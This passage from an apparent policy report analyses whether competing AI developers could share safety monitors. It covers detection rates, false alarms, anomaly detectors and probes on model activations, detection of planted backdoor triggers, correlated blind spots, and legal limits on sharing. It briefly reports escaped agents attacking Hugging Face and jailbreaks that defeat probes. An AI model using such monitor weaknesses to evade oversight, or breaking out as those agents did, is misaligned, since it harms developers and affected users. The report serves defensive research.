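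Synthetic sessions are most useful for training a hazard classifier or testing a monitor. They make a poor baseline for an anomaly detector, which has to learn what is normal for the recipient's agents. There is no well-known case of a frontier developer giving a competitor synthetic sessions modelled on its own agents' logs.

**Training across sites.** In federated learning, several organisations train one detector without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own logs and sends only its weight changes to a coordinator, which averages them and sends the result back. For a Mahalanobis detector, the participants can combine their means and covariances instead.

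Averages hide little when there are only two participants. Suppose developer A has 1,000 sessions with an average of 4 connections, and developer B has 3,000 sessions. The coordinator announces a combined average of 7 over 4,000 sessions. A can then work out B's average exactly:

(7 × 4,000 − 4 × 1,000) / 3,000 = 8

With twenty participants, A would learn only the average of the other nineteen. Changes in weights can also leak details of the data used to produce them, so participants may need to add random noise, which makes the detector less accurate.

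A combined baseline can also make an anomaly detector worse. If the variance at each developer is 4, the combined variance is 7, because it also includes the difference between the two developers' averages. A session with 10 connections is 3 standard deviations above developer A's own average, but only about 1.1 above the combined average. With a threshold of 2.5, A's own detector would flag the session and the shared one would miss it. Training across sites suits hazard classifiers better, because developers are more likely to agree on what a dangerous request looks like than on what a normal session looks like. Phone makers and hospitals have used federated learning, but there is no well-known example of frontier rivals using it to train a safety monitor.

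**Matching incident signatures.** Developers may only want to know whether others have seen the same attack. Each could make a list of signatures, such as the internet addresses behind suspicious traffic, and use cryptography to compare the lists without revealing them. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) describes a version for many participants. If S_i is participant i's list and I is the set of addresses that appear on at least t of the lists, participant i learns only

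I ∩ S_i

With five developers and t set at 3, a developer learns which of its own addresses at least two others have also recorded. It learns nothing about addresses it never recorded. A match still reveals that others have had the same trouble, and a dishonest member could add guesses to its list to see whether they match. The computer that coordinates the comparison also receives its own result, so the members have to agree on who runs it.

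The paper's example comes from ordinary network security. In a Canadian programme, 106 research and education institutions send readable logs to a central body, which is simple but creates privacy risks. Private matching would remove much of that risk.

Exact matching fails if an attacker changes a single word of a malicious prompt. *BinaryShield* (2025) instead turns each suspicious prompt into a fingerprint, a string of ones and zeros that is similar for similar prompts. Before sharing it, the service flips some of the bits at random. Each bit keeps its true value with probability

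p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

where a larger α means less noise and less privacy. Two services that receive the same prompt and add noise separately will then produce somewhat different fingerprints. With an illustrative length of 256 bits, the numbers work out as follows:

| α | Chance that a bit keeps its value | Average difference for the same prompt | Average difference for unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
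| 0 | 50% | 128 bits | 128 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 101 bits | 128 bits |
| 3 | 95% | 23 bits | 128 bits |

At α = 0 the fingerprints are pure noise and can't be matched. At α = 3 a match is easy to recognise, and the researchers consider the original prompt hard to reconstruct. But anyone who can recognise a match can also guess a prompt, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the shared one. The paper supports the method with experiments, which fall short of an exchange between competing developers.

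Recipients also can't tell from fingerprints whether to believe the sender. Digital signatures help by proving who published a warning and that nobody has altered it since. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a signed public feed of attack patterns for prompt-shield, an open-source tool that detects malicious instructions hidden in text. It notes that commercial catalogues of attacks are proprietary, and that this feed was the only known use of the approach for language-model security. The signature protects recipients from forgeries, but anyone can read the feed.

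Any of these exchanges would need an organisation to run it. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and models with secret loyalties, recommends that the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where frontier developers, data-centre operators and national security agencies share intelligence about threats. The American government's AI Action Plan had already proposed a similar centre for critical industries that use AI, rather than for the companies that build it. A centre for developers could help American companies warn one another, but a Chinese developer would be unlikely to join a body that includes American security agencies, and the agencies would probably not admit one.

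## How well detectors work, and whether they would work on a rival's system

A shared detector is useful only if it catches hazardous behaviour on the recipient's own systems without raising more false alarms than the recipient's staff can handle. Limiting false alarms is difficult because hazardous sessions are rare.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a developer's agents run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 10 are hazardous. A detector that catches 99% of hazardous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will find about 10 hazardous sessions and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If each alarm takes six minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 1,000 hours.

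In general,

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of sessions that are hazardous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. With π at 1 in 100,000 and d at 99%, the result depends almost entirely on f:

| False-positive rate | False alarms in 1,000,000 sessions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
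| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

The false-positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be real. A higher detection rate can't make up for false alarms, since going from 99% to 100% catches only 0.1 more sessions on average.

A rate that low is also hard to prove. To be 95% confident that a detector achieves it, a developer would need to run the detector on about 300,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. Researchers usually report results at a false-positive rate of 1% or 5%, and a 5% rate would produce 50,000 false alarms in the example.

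Developers can reduce the burden by adding a second check that looks only at flagged sessions. If it keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, reviewers see about 9 real alarms and 100 false ones. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what happens after each one. In a million sessions, 10,000 false alarms may be acceptable if the detector only asks the agent's owner to confirm an action, but probably not if it stops the agent halfway through repairing a customer's website.

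The same detector is more useful to a careless developer. If 1,000 of the rival's million sessions are hazardous, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate catches 990 of them and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so 9% of its alarms are real. A developer may therefore find a monitor too noisy for its own use but still worth giving to a rival whose agents go wrong a hundred times as often.

### Anomaly detectors on language models

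The false-positive rates in published experiments are far above 1 in 100,000. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tested anomaly detectors on six open models. For each model, they collected about 206,000 safe examples and recorded the activations at the end of the model's response. They then tested the detectors on requests for harmful content, hateful language and attacks designed to bypass a model's safety training.

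The study compared established methods, including Mahalanobis distance, with two of its own. Both of its methods sort the safe examples into clusters of similar cases and use features from a sparse autoencoder. One measures how far a new case lies from the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only the features that are most often active. The other uses a small network fitted to that cluster and measures how badly it reconstructs the case.

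The table gives the share of unsafe cases that each approach caught at a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Model | Mahalanobis distance | Best anomaly detector for that model | Probe trained on labelled harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 26% | 36% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 46% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46% | 64% | 96% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64% | 64% | 94% |
| Ministral 8B | 46% | 69% | 96% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 42% | 73% | 95% |

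The best of these anomaly detectors would find only 7 of the 10 hazardous sessions in the earlier example, while raising 50,000 false alarms. The probe did much better, though its advantage would probably shrink on a kind of harm that nobody had labelled yet.

Many researchers summarise a detector by its AUROC, on which guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. This can be misleading for a monitor. One of the new detectors had an AUROC of 93.7 on Llama 3 and 91.4 on Ministral, yet at a 5% false-positive rate it caught 46% of the unsafe cases on Llama 3 and 68% on Ministral. A developer has to choose a threshold, so it should care more about the detection rate at a given false-positive rate than about AUROC.

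False alarms rose sharply when Chen and colleagues introduced new kinds of harmless material, namely everyday sentence-completion questions and ordinary requests for help. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe cases, the same detector flagged 12% to 92% of the new ones, depending on the model.

The false-alarm rate also varied widely within the familiar material. On Llama 3, 98 clusters contained at least ten safe examples. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms overall, the detector flagged no safe examples in 71 of these clusters and more than half of the safe examples in 7 others. Customers whose work falls in one of those 7 would find the monitor almost unusable.

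Chen and colleagues largely fixed this by adjusting the scores separately in each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe cases and 1% of the new harmless ones. False alarms on the new material then fell to 4% or less on every model, and the detector caught 68% to 98% of unsafe cases. The fix needs no retraining, so a recipient could apply it with little computing power. But the labelled examples came from the same two sources of harmless material as the test, so the results don't show how the detector would handle a third. The researchers warn that an operator annoyed by false alarms may loosen the threshold and miss more real hazards, and they don't recommend replacing supervised detectors with anomaly detectors.

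### Looking for unusual mechanisms

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models and tools openly, ran the mechanistic anomaly detection experiments described earlier, in which models answer correctly for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob. The group's *mad research update* reported an average AUROC of 95 for a simple detector on the first version, which used only those two names.

Johnston and colleagues used the harder version with more names, on which the Mahalanobis detector averaged 82 for a model from the French company Mistral and 74 for Meta's Llama 3.1. More elaborate features brought little improvement. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported that its new methods, which estimate how each part of a computation affects the answer, didn't consistently beat methods that use only activations.

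A more recent method has done much better on planted backdoors. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to a model's weights and record how each change affects the model's error on a given case. They don't know the correct answer for a new case, so they measure the error against the model's original answer. If the model handles two cases by the same mechanism, a change that raises the error on one should also raise it on the other.

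For example, suppose three changes produce errors of 1, 2 and 3 on a trusted case. A new case with errors of 2, 3 and 4 is perfectly correlated with the trusted case, so the model probably handles both the same way. A case with errors of 3, 2 and 3 has a correlation of zero with the trusted case. If this case is equally unrelated to the other trusted cases, the detector flags it.

Keenan and colleagues trained models to give a fixed hateful reply whenever a trigger appeared. They compared their method with four detectors that use activations, and the results below are AUROCs:

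| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the four activation detectors | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a tag in the prompt | 94.3 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a tag in the prompt | 97.3 | 97.6 | 99.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 55.4 | 76.1 | 98.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to hide the trigger from activation detectors | 66.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

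The third row is the most relevant to agents, because the model has to infer something from the context and no single word reveals the trigger. The Mahalanobis detector did little better than guessing in that case.

These are still artificial faults. A model that suddenly replies with a hateful sentence has switched to a very different behaviour, whereas an agent that goes slightly beyond its task may be using much the same mechanisms as before. A developer also can't tell from an AUROC near 100 whether the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

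The method also takes a lot of computing. An activation detector typically needs the model to process each case once, but this one needs repeated processing and calculations of how the weights affect the error. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a detector that needs less computing to pick out suspicious cases, and theirs to confirm them. The detector in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* needs no labelled examples, but its user must train a reference copy for every model to be monitored, which takes about as much computing as a short round of instruction training.

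### Probes and classifiers in commercial products

The best evidence from a commercial product concerns detectors of known harms. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google has since used their findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

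Cyberattacks are a hard case because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Someone who asks how a piece of malware spreads may be writing it or removing it. A monitor that flags every such question would drive away security staff, who are among the model's most valuable users, so Kramár and colleagues gave false positives the most weight when they set their thresholds.

A developer could have a second language model read every request. The best-known monitors of this type are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which red teams spent thousands of hours trying to defeat. Kramár and colleagues cite them as evidence that language-model classifiers can be effective. But if the second model is about as capable as the first, monitoring can double the cost of the service. A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor because it reads activations that the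 monitored model has already computed.

Kramár and colleagues' best probes were about as accurate as classifiers based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. A combined system, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Flash, worked better still. One version made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Passing 8% of requests to Flash reduced errors further, though the margin of error was wide.

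The main weakness was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A standard linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short harmful passage in a long document hardly affects the result. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so the researchers instead designed probes that rely on the highest-scoring part of the prompt, which helped considerably.

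Jailbreaks and conversations with several turns remained difficult, and the improved probes did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the defence. The probes read only the user's request. Detecting an agent that receives a harmless request and then strays from it would require a monitor that reads the agent's actions or the activations behind them.

Kramár and colleagues offer their work as a case study for other frontier developers who want to use probes. A rival could save a good deal of money by learning from it which designs fail on long prompts and how to combine a probe with a language model. The rival would still need its own labelled attacks and harmless traffic, and access to its own model's activations.

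### Using a detector on another developer's model

Settings carry over to a new model less well than trained detectors or methods do. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the same detection method needed a threshold of 18.9 on Google's Gemma 4 and 2,094 on OpenAI's GPT-oss to give 5% false alarms. A developer that used Gemma 4's threshold on GPT-oss would flag nearly everything, and one that did the reverse would flag almost nothing.

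The choice of method doesn't carry over reliably either. The best anomaly detector on Ministral was a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that draws a boundary around the safe examples. It caught 69% of unsafe cases there but only 19% on Llama 3. No method was best on all six models. So even if a developer honestly tells a rival which detector works best on its own system, that detector may work poorly on the rival's.

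EleutherAI found something similar. It developed its detectors on Mistral and held out Llama 3.1 for testing. The detectors worked about equally well on both models for arithmetic questions, but much worse on Llama for the other questions. For questions about city populations, the average AUROC across all detectors was 90.9 on Mistral and 49.4 on Llama, which is no better than guessing.

The comparison has flaws. In the population questions, the correct answer was always "true" in the examples used to fit the detectors and always "false" in the normal cases used to test them. Llama had also learned the faulty rule less thoroughly than Mistral, but the detectors still failed on some tasks where it had clearly learned the rule. EleutherAI put the work aside after its *mad research update 2* concluded that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods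 reliably detecting it.

Detection worked well where the activations for normal and faulty reasoning were far apart, and they were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. A recipient can't measure that distance in advance without examples of the faulty behaviour. It could plant a fault in a copy of its model and test whether the detector finds it, but a naturally occurring fault may look different.

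Both sets of experiments refitted the detectors for each model, so they test whether a method transfers. Fewer experiments have trained a detector on one model and run it on another. The anchored probes described earlier gave some of the most encouraging results of this kind, but training a detector on one developer's private agent and testing it on a rival's would be much more informative.

A monitor that reads text or logs avoids the problem of incompatible activations, but it still depends on what its makers treated as normal. A detector built around English-language work could raise constant false alarms at a company whose customers write in Chinese, much as one of Feng and colleagues' detectors did with Swahili.

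A recipient can correct part of this with little data. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, about ten labelled examples of unsafe behaviour and ten of the new harmless material raised one detector's AUROC from a range of 27–75 to 73–89. The adjusted detector is still far too weak to find 10 sessions in a million, but the improvement suggests that a shared detector should come with instructions for adjusting it.

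Developers also don't know whether detection gets easier or harder as models improve. Chen and colleagues had by far their worst results on the smallest model, which suggests that more capable models represent harmful content more clearly. But Johnston and colleagues had worse results on Llama than on the less capable Mistral. Neither comparison includes a model close to the frontier.

Sharing a monitor is less valuable if it works poorly on the rival's system. In the earlier break-even example, a monitor that stopped 60% of escapes and covered 80% of the rival's agents removed about 48% of the risk. If it stops only 30% of escapes on the rival's system, it removes 24%. With an accident risk of 2% and a loss of 500, the monitor's value to the sharer falls from 4.8 to 2.4. A developer that wants to justify sharing should therefore use detection rates measured on the recipient's agents.

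### The break-in at Hugging Face

False alarms matter less when hazardous behaviour is common, as it was among the escaped agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of the roughly 1,200 agents took part, whereas the example had 10 hazardous sessions in a million.

Suppose half of the 1,200 agents took part in an attack and a detector matched the lowest of the best results found by Chen and colleagues, catching 36% of hazardous cases and wrongly flagging 5% of harmless ones. It would raise 216 real alarms and 30 false ones, so 88% of its alarms would be real. Even a detector too noisy for everyday use might reveal an attack on this scale.

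This assumes that the detector treats the attack as unusual. In a test of hacking ability, agents may scan networks and guess passwords all day, and a baseline made from such tests would count this as normal. A monitor could still compare each connection with a list of machines that the agents are allowed to contact. Detection would then depend more on the server's address than on how unusual the agent's behaviour is.

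The calculation also assumes that the detector has an independent chance of catching each agent. With a 36% detection rate, the chance of missing all of the first ten attackers would then be about 1%. But agents that run on the same model and copy one another's methods are likely to be similar, so a detector that misses one may well miss the rest. If all ten were identical, the chance of missing them all could be 64%.

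Speed matters as much as the number of alarms. A detector that reports the next morning can help investigators explain an attack, but it can't stop one. To judge whether a shared monitor would have prevented an incident like this, a developer should measure the time from the first hazardous action to the alarm, and from the alarm to someone halting the agents. Published AUROCs don't measure either delay.

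### When rivals share a blind spot

Different detectors can also make correlated errors. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines this problem for AI safety in general. Developers often rely on defence in depth, which means using several protections in the hope that at least one will work. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with one protection.

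Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems and found that the ones easiest to adopt, including training on human feedback, share almost all of the weaknesses they considered. They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments. They did not cover monitoring, but the same reasoning applies to detectors that rivals share.

If any given detector has a 30% chance of missing a new kind of hazardous behaviour, an average of 1.5 out of five developers will miss it, whether they share one detector or use five independent ones. But the chance that all five miss it at once is 30% with a shared detector and about 0.2% with independent ones.

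A shared detector can fail for all five developers at once. This matters if five simultaneous accidents are much worse than five separate ones, for example because the same emergency teams have to deal with all of them. If the detectors are independent, at least one developer will almost certainly notice the new behaviour and can alert the others, whereas a shared detector has a 30% chance of missing it for everyone. An attacker who finds a way past a shared detector can also use it against all five developers.

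These are weaker objections when the rival has no detector at all. Suppose that developer A's detector has a 30% chance of missing the behaviour, and that developer B could build a weaker one with a 40% chance of missing it. If the two detectors fail independently, B's options are:

| What B uses | Chance that B misses the behaviour | Chance that A and B both miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 30% |
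| A's detector | 30% | 30% |
| Its own detector | 40% | 12% |
| Both detectors | 12% | 12% |

If B has no detector, giving it A's greatly reduces B's risk and doesn't make a joint failure any more likely, because B would have missed the behaviour anyway. If A's detector replaces one that B has or would have built, B becomes slightly safer on its own, but a joint failure becomes two and a half times as likely.

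The last row depends on the two detectors failing for different reasons, which different designs don't guarantee. Johnston and colleagues compared their detectors' performance across many tasks and layers of a model. The Mahalanobis detector's results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a detector based on nearby trusted cases, and 0.99 with those of one that counts unfamiliar features. The tasks that defeated one usually defeated the others. These correlations describe performance on whole tasks rather than individual errors, but they suggest that two developers could build separate activation detectors and still have many of the same blind spots.

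The Mahalanobis results correlated less strongly (0.60) with those of a detector that estimates how parts of the computation affect the answer. But simply combining the two kinds of information didn't improve detection. The method of Keenan and colleagues may combine better with an activation detector, since it succeeded in several cases where activation detectors did badly. Nobody has yet measured how often the two fail together on a frontier developer's agents.

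Dung and Mai recommend prioritizing techniques that fail for different reasons, even if some of them are less reliable. If a rival already has a reasonable detector, a developer should therefore offer a different kind rather than a slightly better version of the same kind, and the rival should keep using its own.

Running both detectors can produce more false alarms. If each wrongly flags a different 1% of harmless sessions, the rival's reviewers have to check about 20,000 false alarms in a million sessions instead of 10,000. A company that can't afford the extra reviewers may switch one detector off, and if it keeps only the one it was given, it will again have the same blind spots as the company that shared it.

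## What competing companies and governments have shared so far

Competing developers have published many safety tools that anyone can use, and some have agreed to warn one another about threats. The American and Chinese governments have done less. By late November 2026 they had agreed to hold talks and set up an alert channel, but their public statements about these plans described sharing views, practices and warnings rather than tools.

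### Warnings between American developers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A vulnerability might be a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, and a threat might be an attempt to break into a developer's systems. The members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of which sell competing AI products.

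The members mainly exchange warnings, sometimes with data attached. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't count the warnings or check how many led to a fix.

The best-known use of the agreement concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Doing this without permission lets a company copy some of a competitor's abilities at a fraction of the research cost. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

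That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account could easily look like a busy customer's. Anthropic said it had noticed patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and had passed technical indicators to other developers. Bloomberg reported in April that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were exchanging information about distillation through the Forum, although uncertainty about competition law limited what they shared.

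The sender loses little by giving such a warning, so c in the break-even rule is close to zero. The warning describes somebody else's misconduct, and the recipient can use it to block the same accounts without learning how the sender's model works. Reporting that its own agents have escaped would harm the sender much more, because it would expose a weakness to competitors and perhaps to regulators. Cooperation against distillation is therefore good evidence that rivals will share warnings about a common adversary, but weak evidence that they will report their own failures.

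### Testing a competitor's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both published their findings on 27 August.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other access to their models and shared the results. Each used tests it had already developed for its own models, so neither had to hand over its methods in advance. In one OpenAI test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined far fewer but gave more wrong answers. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with simulated misuse, while o3 did well on many of the tests.

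Each company learned something that its own tests might have missed. But the models were already on sale, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the results came out. A competitor that tests an unreleased model could prevent more harm, but it would also learn what its rival was about to sell.

Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models to test how the models themselves behaved, so the exercise didn't test monitors. To compare monitors, they would have had to leave these safeguards on and record what each one caught.

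A few weeks before the results appeared, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still provide access for safety tests. This suggests that two companies can keep a narrow safety exchange going during a commercial dispute, at least when either can end it at any time.

### Detectors that anyone can download

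Several developers have released finished detectors, with the weights or code that a competitor would need to run them.

| Release | Developer | What it examines | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | Meta | Prompts and answers | Change the list of harms and train it further |
| LlamaFirewall (2025) | Meta | Prompts, an agent's written reasoning and the code it produces | Choose which checks to run |
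| Qwen3Guard (2025) | Alibaba | Prompts and answers, including answers that a model is still writing | Choose how strictly to treat borderline cases |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | OpenAI | Any text, judged against a written policy | Write the policy |

Most of these tools look for known kinds of harm. LlamaFirewall is most similar to the agent monitor because it includes a check on whether the agent's reasoning still serves the user's request. But that check relies on a language model's judgement and doesn't compare the agent with a record of normal work.

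In 2024 Nvidia further trained Meta's detector, Llama Guard, on about 11,000 human-labelled exchanges and released the result as part of a project called Aegis. Nvidia's language models compete with Meta's, but Nvidia also sells Meta chips. The case shows that a company will build on a competitor's detector when it can retrain that detector, but the two companies are not close rivals.

Meta's licence also limits who can use Llama Guard. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need Meta's permission, so the detector is not freely available to Meta's largest competitors.

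Alibaba's classifier Qwen3Guard shows that detectors can also come from China, as Sheehan predicted of safety research in general. An American developer can download it, inspect its weights and run it locally, but it could still contain a hidden trigger.

With OpenAI's release, the recipient writes the policy in ordinary language, and the model checks whether a text breaks it. This helps a company whose idea of harm differs from OpenAI's, but it also supports Remler's worry about censorship.

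PhotoDNA is an older example that comes closer to one company privately giving a safety tool to another. Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed it in 2009 to find known images of child sexual abuse. It turns each image into a numerical signature that changes little when someone resizes the image, then compares it with a list of signatures from known images. Microsoft licensed PhotoDNA to other companies for free, and Facebook adopted it in 2011.

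PhotoDNA was unusually easy to share. The law defines child sexual abuse material in much the same way for every company, and companies have little to disagree about when the detector looks for a list of known images. The signatures reveal nothing about Microsoft's other products. An anomaly detector has none of these advantages, because normal operation differs between developers and each developer's baseline comes from its own customers' activity.

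Developers have also released testing tools. In October 2025 Anthropic published Petri, in which one AI model tests another over many turns by playing a user and simulating tools. A third model scores the transcript for signs of deception and other problems. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, the open testing software from the British institute, and first tried it on 14 models, including several from competitors.

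A testing tool such as Petri is more widely useful than a trained detector because it doesn't have to fit the activations of the recipient's model. A developer can run it on any model that accepts text. But Petri finds problems in staged conversations before release, so it can't stop an agent that misbehaves a month later.

### A standard built from existing defences

FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety, compared developers' safeguards in July 2026 and proposed a minimum standard built from defences that competitors already use. Under this approach, rivals share a rule and evidence that it is practical, without having to share code.

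Suppose one developer screens prompts before its model reads them, another checks answers before users see them, and a third suspends accounts that keep asking for dangerous material. A standard requiring all three defences would make each developer add the two it lacks. No developer could easily call any of these defences impossible, because a competitor already runs it. Developers may still object to the total cost, since none has yet had to pay for all three.

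The proposal also partly addresses the objection that a rule gives weak developers only a target. A developer can see that a particular defence works and roughly what it does, which narrows the search. The developer still has to work out how to make the defence accurate enough for its own service.

A minimum standard can cause legal trouble if competitors also agree not to exceed it. In 1955 American carmakers agreed to share patents on pollution-control equipment royalty-free. The Justice Department sued in 1969, alleging that they had used the arrangement to avoid competing over the equipment and to delay installing it. The companies settled without a trial, under terms that barred such conduct.

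The European Commission brought a similar case half a century later. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. The companies were allowed to discuss technical questions, such as how drivers would refill the cleaning fluid, but not to restrict competition over cleaner exhaust.

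An AI standard could go wrong in the same way. Developers might agree that every agent needs a monitor that stops at least 60% of staged escapes. If they also agree not to advertise monitors that stop 90%, they remove a reason to build better ones.

### Why publication is easier than a private exchange

Competition law makes some ways of sharing information safer than others, but the safest are poorly suited to warnings. Under a policy in force from 1996 to 2023, American agencies would not normally challenge a survey of health-care providers' prices and costs if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and the published results were too general to identify a provider. At least five providers also had to contribute, with none supplying more than a quarter of any figure.

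Unlike the information shared under the old health-care model, a warning about an escaping agent has to be fresh and specific, and only three or four companies may have anything to contribute. This doesn't make the warning unlawful, because a jailbreak is much less sensitive for competition than health-care prices. But lawyers can't simply reuse the old model, which the agencies have withdrawn anyway.

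Congress gave companies more direct protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts exchanges of cyber-threat information from antitrust law. Congress set the act to expire after ten years, and companies have depended on extensions since then. Because the act covers cybersecurity rather than AI safety as a whole, its definitions would fit an account of how an agent broke into a server fairly well, but might not fit a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen.

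Trade-secret law also discourages sharing. American law protects a secret only if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it. A developer that publishes its monitor permanently loses that protection. It can keep the protection by giving the monitor to one competitor under a confidentiality agreement. But if the competitor later releases a similar monitor, it may have to prove in court that its engineers didn't use what they had seen, so its lawyers may tell it not to look at the developer's monitor.

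Export controls also favour publication. The Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules for products with both civilian and military uses, generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, though there are exceptions, including some for encryption. They do cover unpublished software from the United States, even if it is harmless.

Exporters don't always need a licence for items that the regulations cover. A simple monitor without sensitive encryption would probably belong to the least controlled class, which most civilian companies in China can receive without a licence. But the Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations that it considers a danger to national security or foreign policy, and exporters typically need a licence to send a listed company anything that the regulations cover. In January 2025 the department added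 Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, to the list.

| How an American developer shares its monitor | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| It publishes the code for everyone, and Zhipu downloads it | Outside the regulations in most cases |
| It sends unpublished code to an unlisted civilian company in China | Covered, but probably without a licence |
| It sends the same unpublished code to Zhipu | Covered, and a licence is required |
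| It shows unpublished source code to a Chinese citizen working in California | Counts as an export to China, so the same tests apply |

In January 2025 the Biden administration made a similar distinction for model weights. It proposed to control the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not published weights. A small detector would have been far below that limit. The Trump administration announced in May that it would drop the rule.

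The regulations also restrict joint work on standards less than they restrict sharing tools. In 2020 the Commerce Department let American companies share some technology with Huawei, which is on its Entity List, for joint work on technical standards. In 2022 it extended the exemption to other companies on the list and to some software. An American engineer could therefore discuss a standard for agent logs with a Chinese company on the list more easily than send it a program that reads those logs.

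A developer that acts alone and publishes for everyone has the simplest position under all these laws. It has no agreement with a competitor, no confidentiality promise to enforce, and usually no need for an export licence. But it can publish only what it is willing to reveal to attackers as well as rivals. Sharing privately makes most sense for a detector that works better when attackers can't study it, but this also involves the most law.

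### Tests by government institutes

National institutes have shared more with each other than companies have, mainly because they belong to allied states and have no products to sell. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 for skills that could help with biological work, cyberattacks and software development. The developers gave them access to the models, and the institutes combined their expertise and compared results.

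The same year, ten members, including the European Union, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched an international network of such institutes, which did not include China. Its first joint exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had already published. Each institute could run its own copy, so nobody had to trust another government with a private model.

The institutes have also tested detectors. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given the American and British institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers to attack. The testers found weaknesses, including ways to hide harmful requests, and Anthropic used the findings to improve the classifiers. OpenAI described a similar exercise with its ChatGPT Agent. Testers combined several flaws into an attack that took control of a user's session about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

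In these cases, a developer gave outsiders close access to an unfinished safeguard and received specific warnings in return. A government tester is easier to share with than a competitor because it has no product to improve. An institute that tests several developers' systems could pass on a general lesson, such as a type of disguise that defeats most classifiers, without saying whose classifier failed. Chinese developers would have less reason to trust an American institute with such access.

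### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Officials exchanged views on risk, but the Americans also raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two governments issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

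In the Lima agreement, the two governments shared a rule but no technique. Both gave up little, because neither had said it wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no way to check compliance, but it gave later officials one specific statement that both leaders had accepted.

The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office. Under President Trump, the subject returned as part of a wider negotiation. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *US can hold AI talks with China* that in May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol on best practices, intended to keep AI models away from non-state actors. He said the Americans could have such discussions "because we are in the lead".

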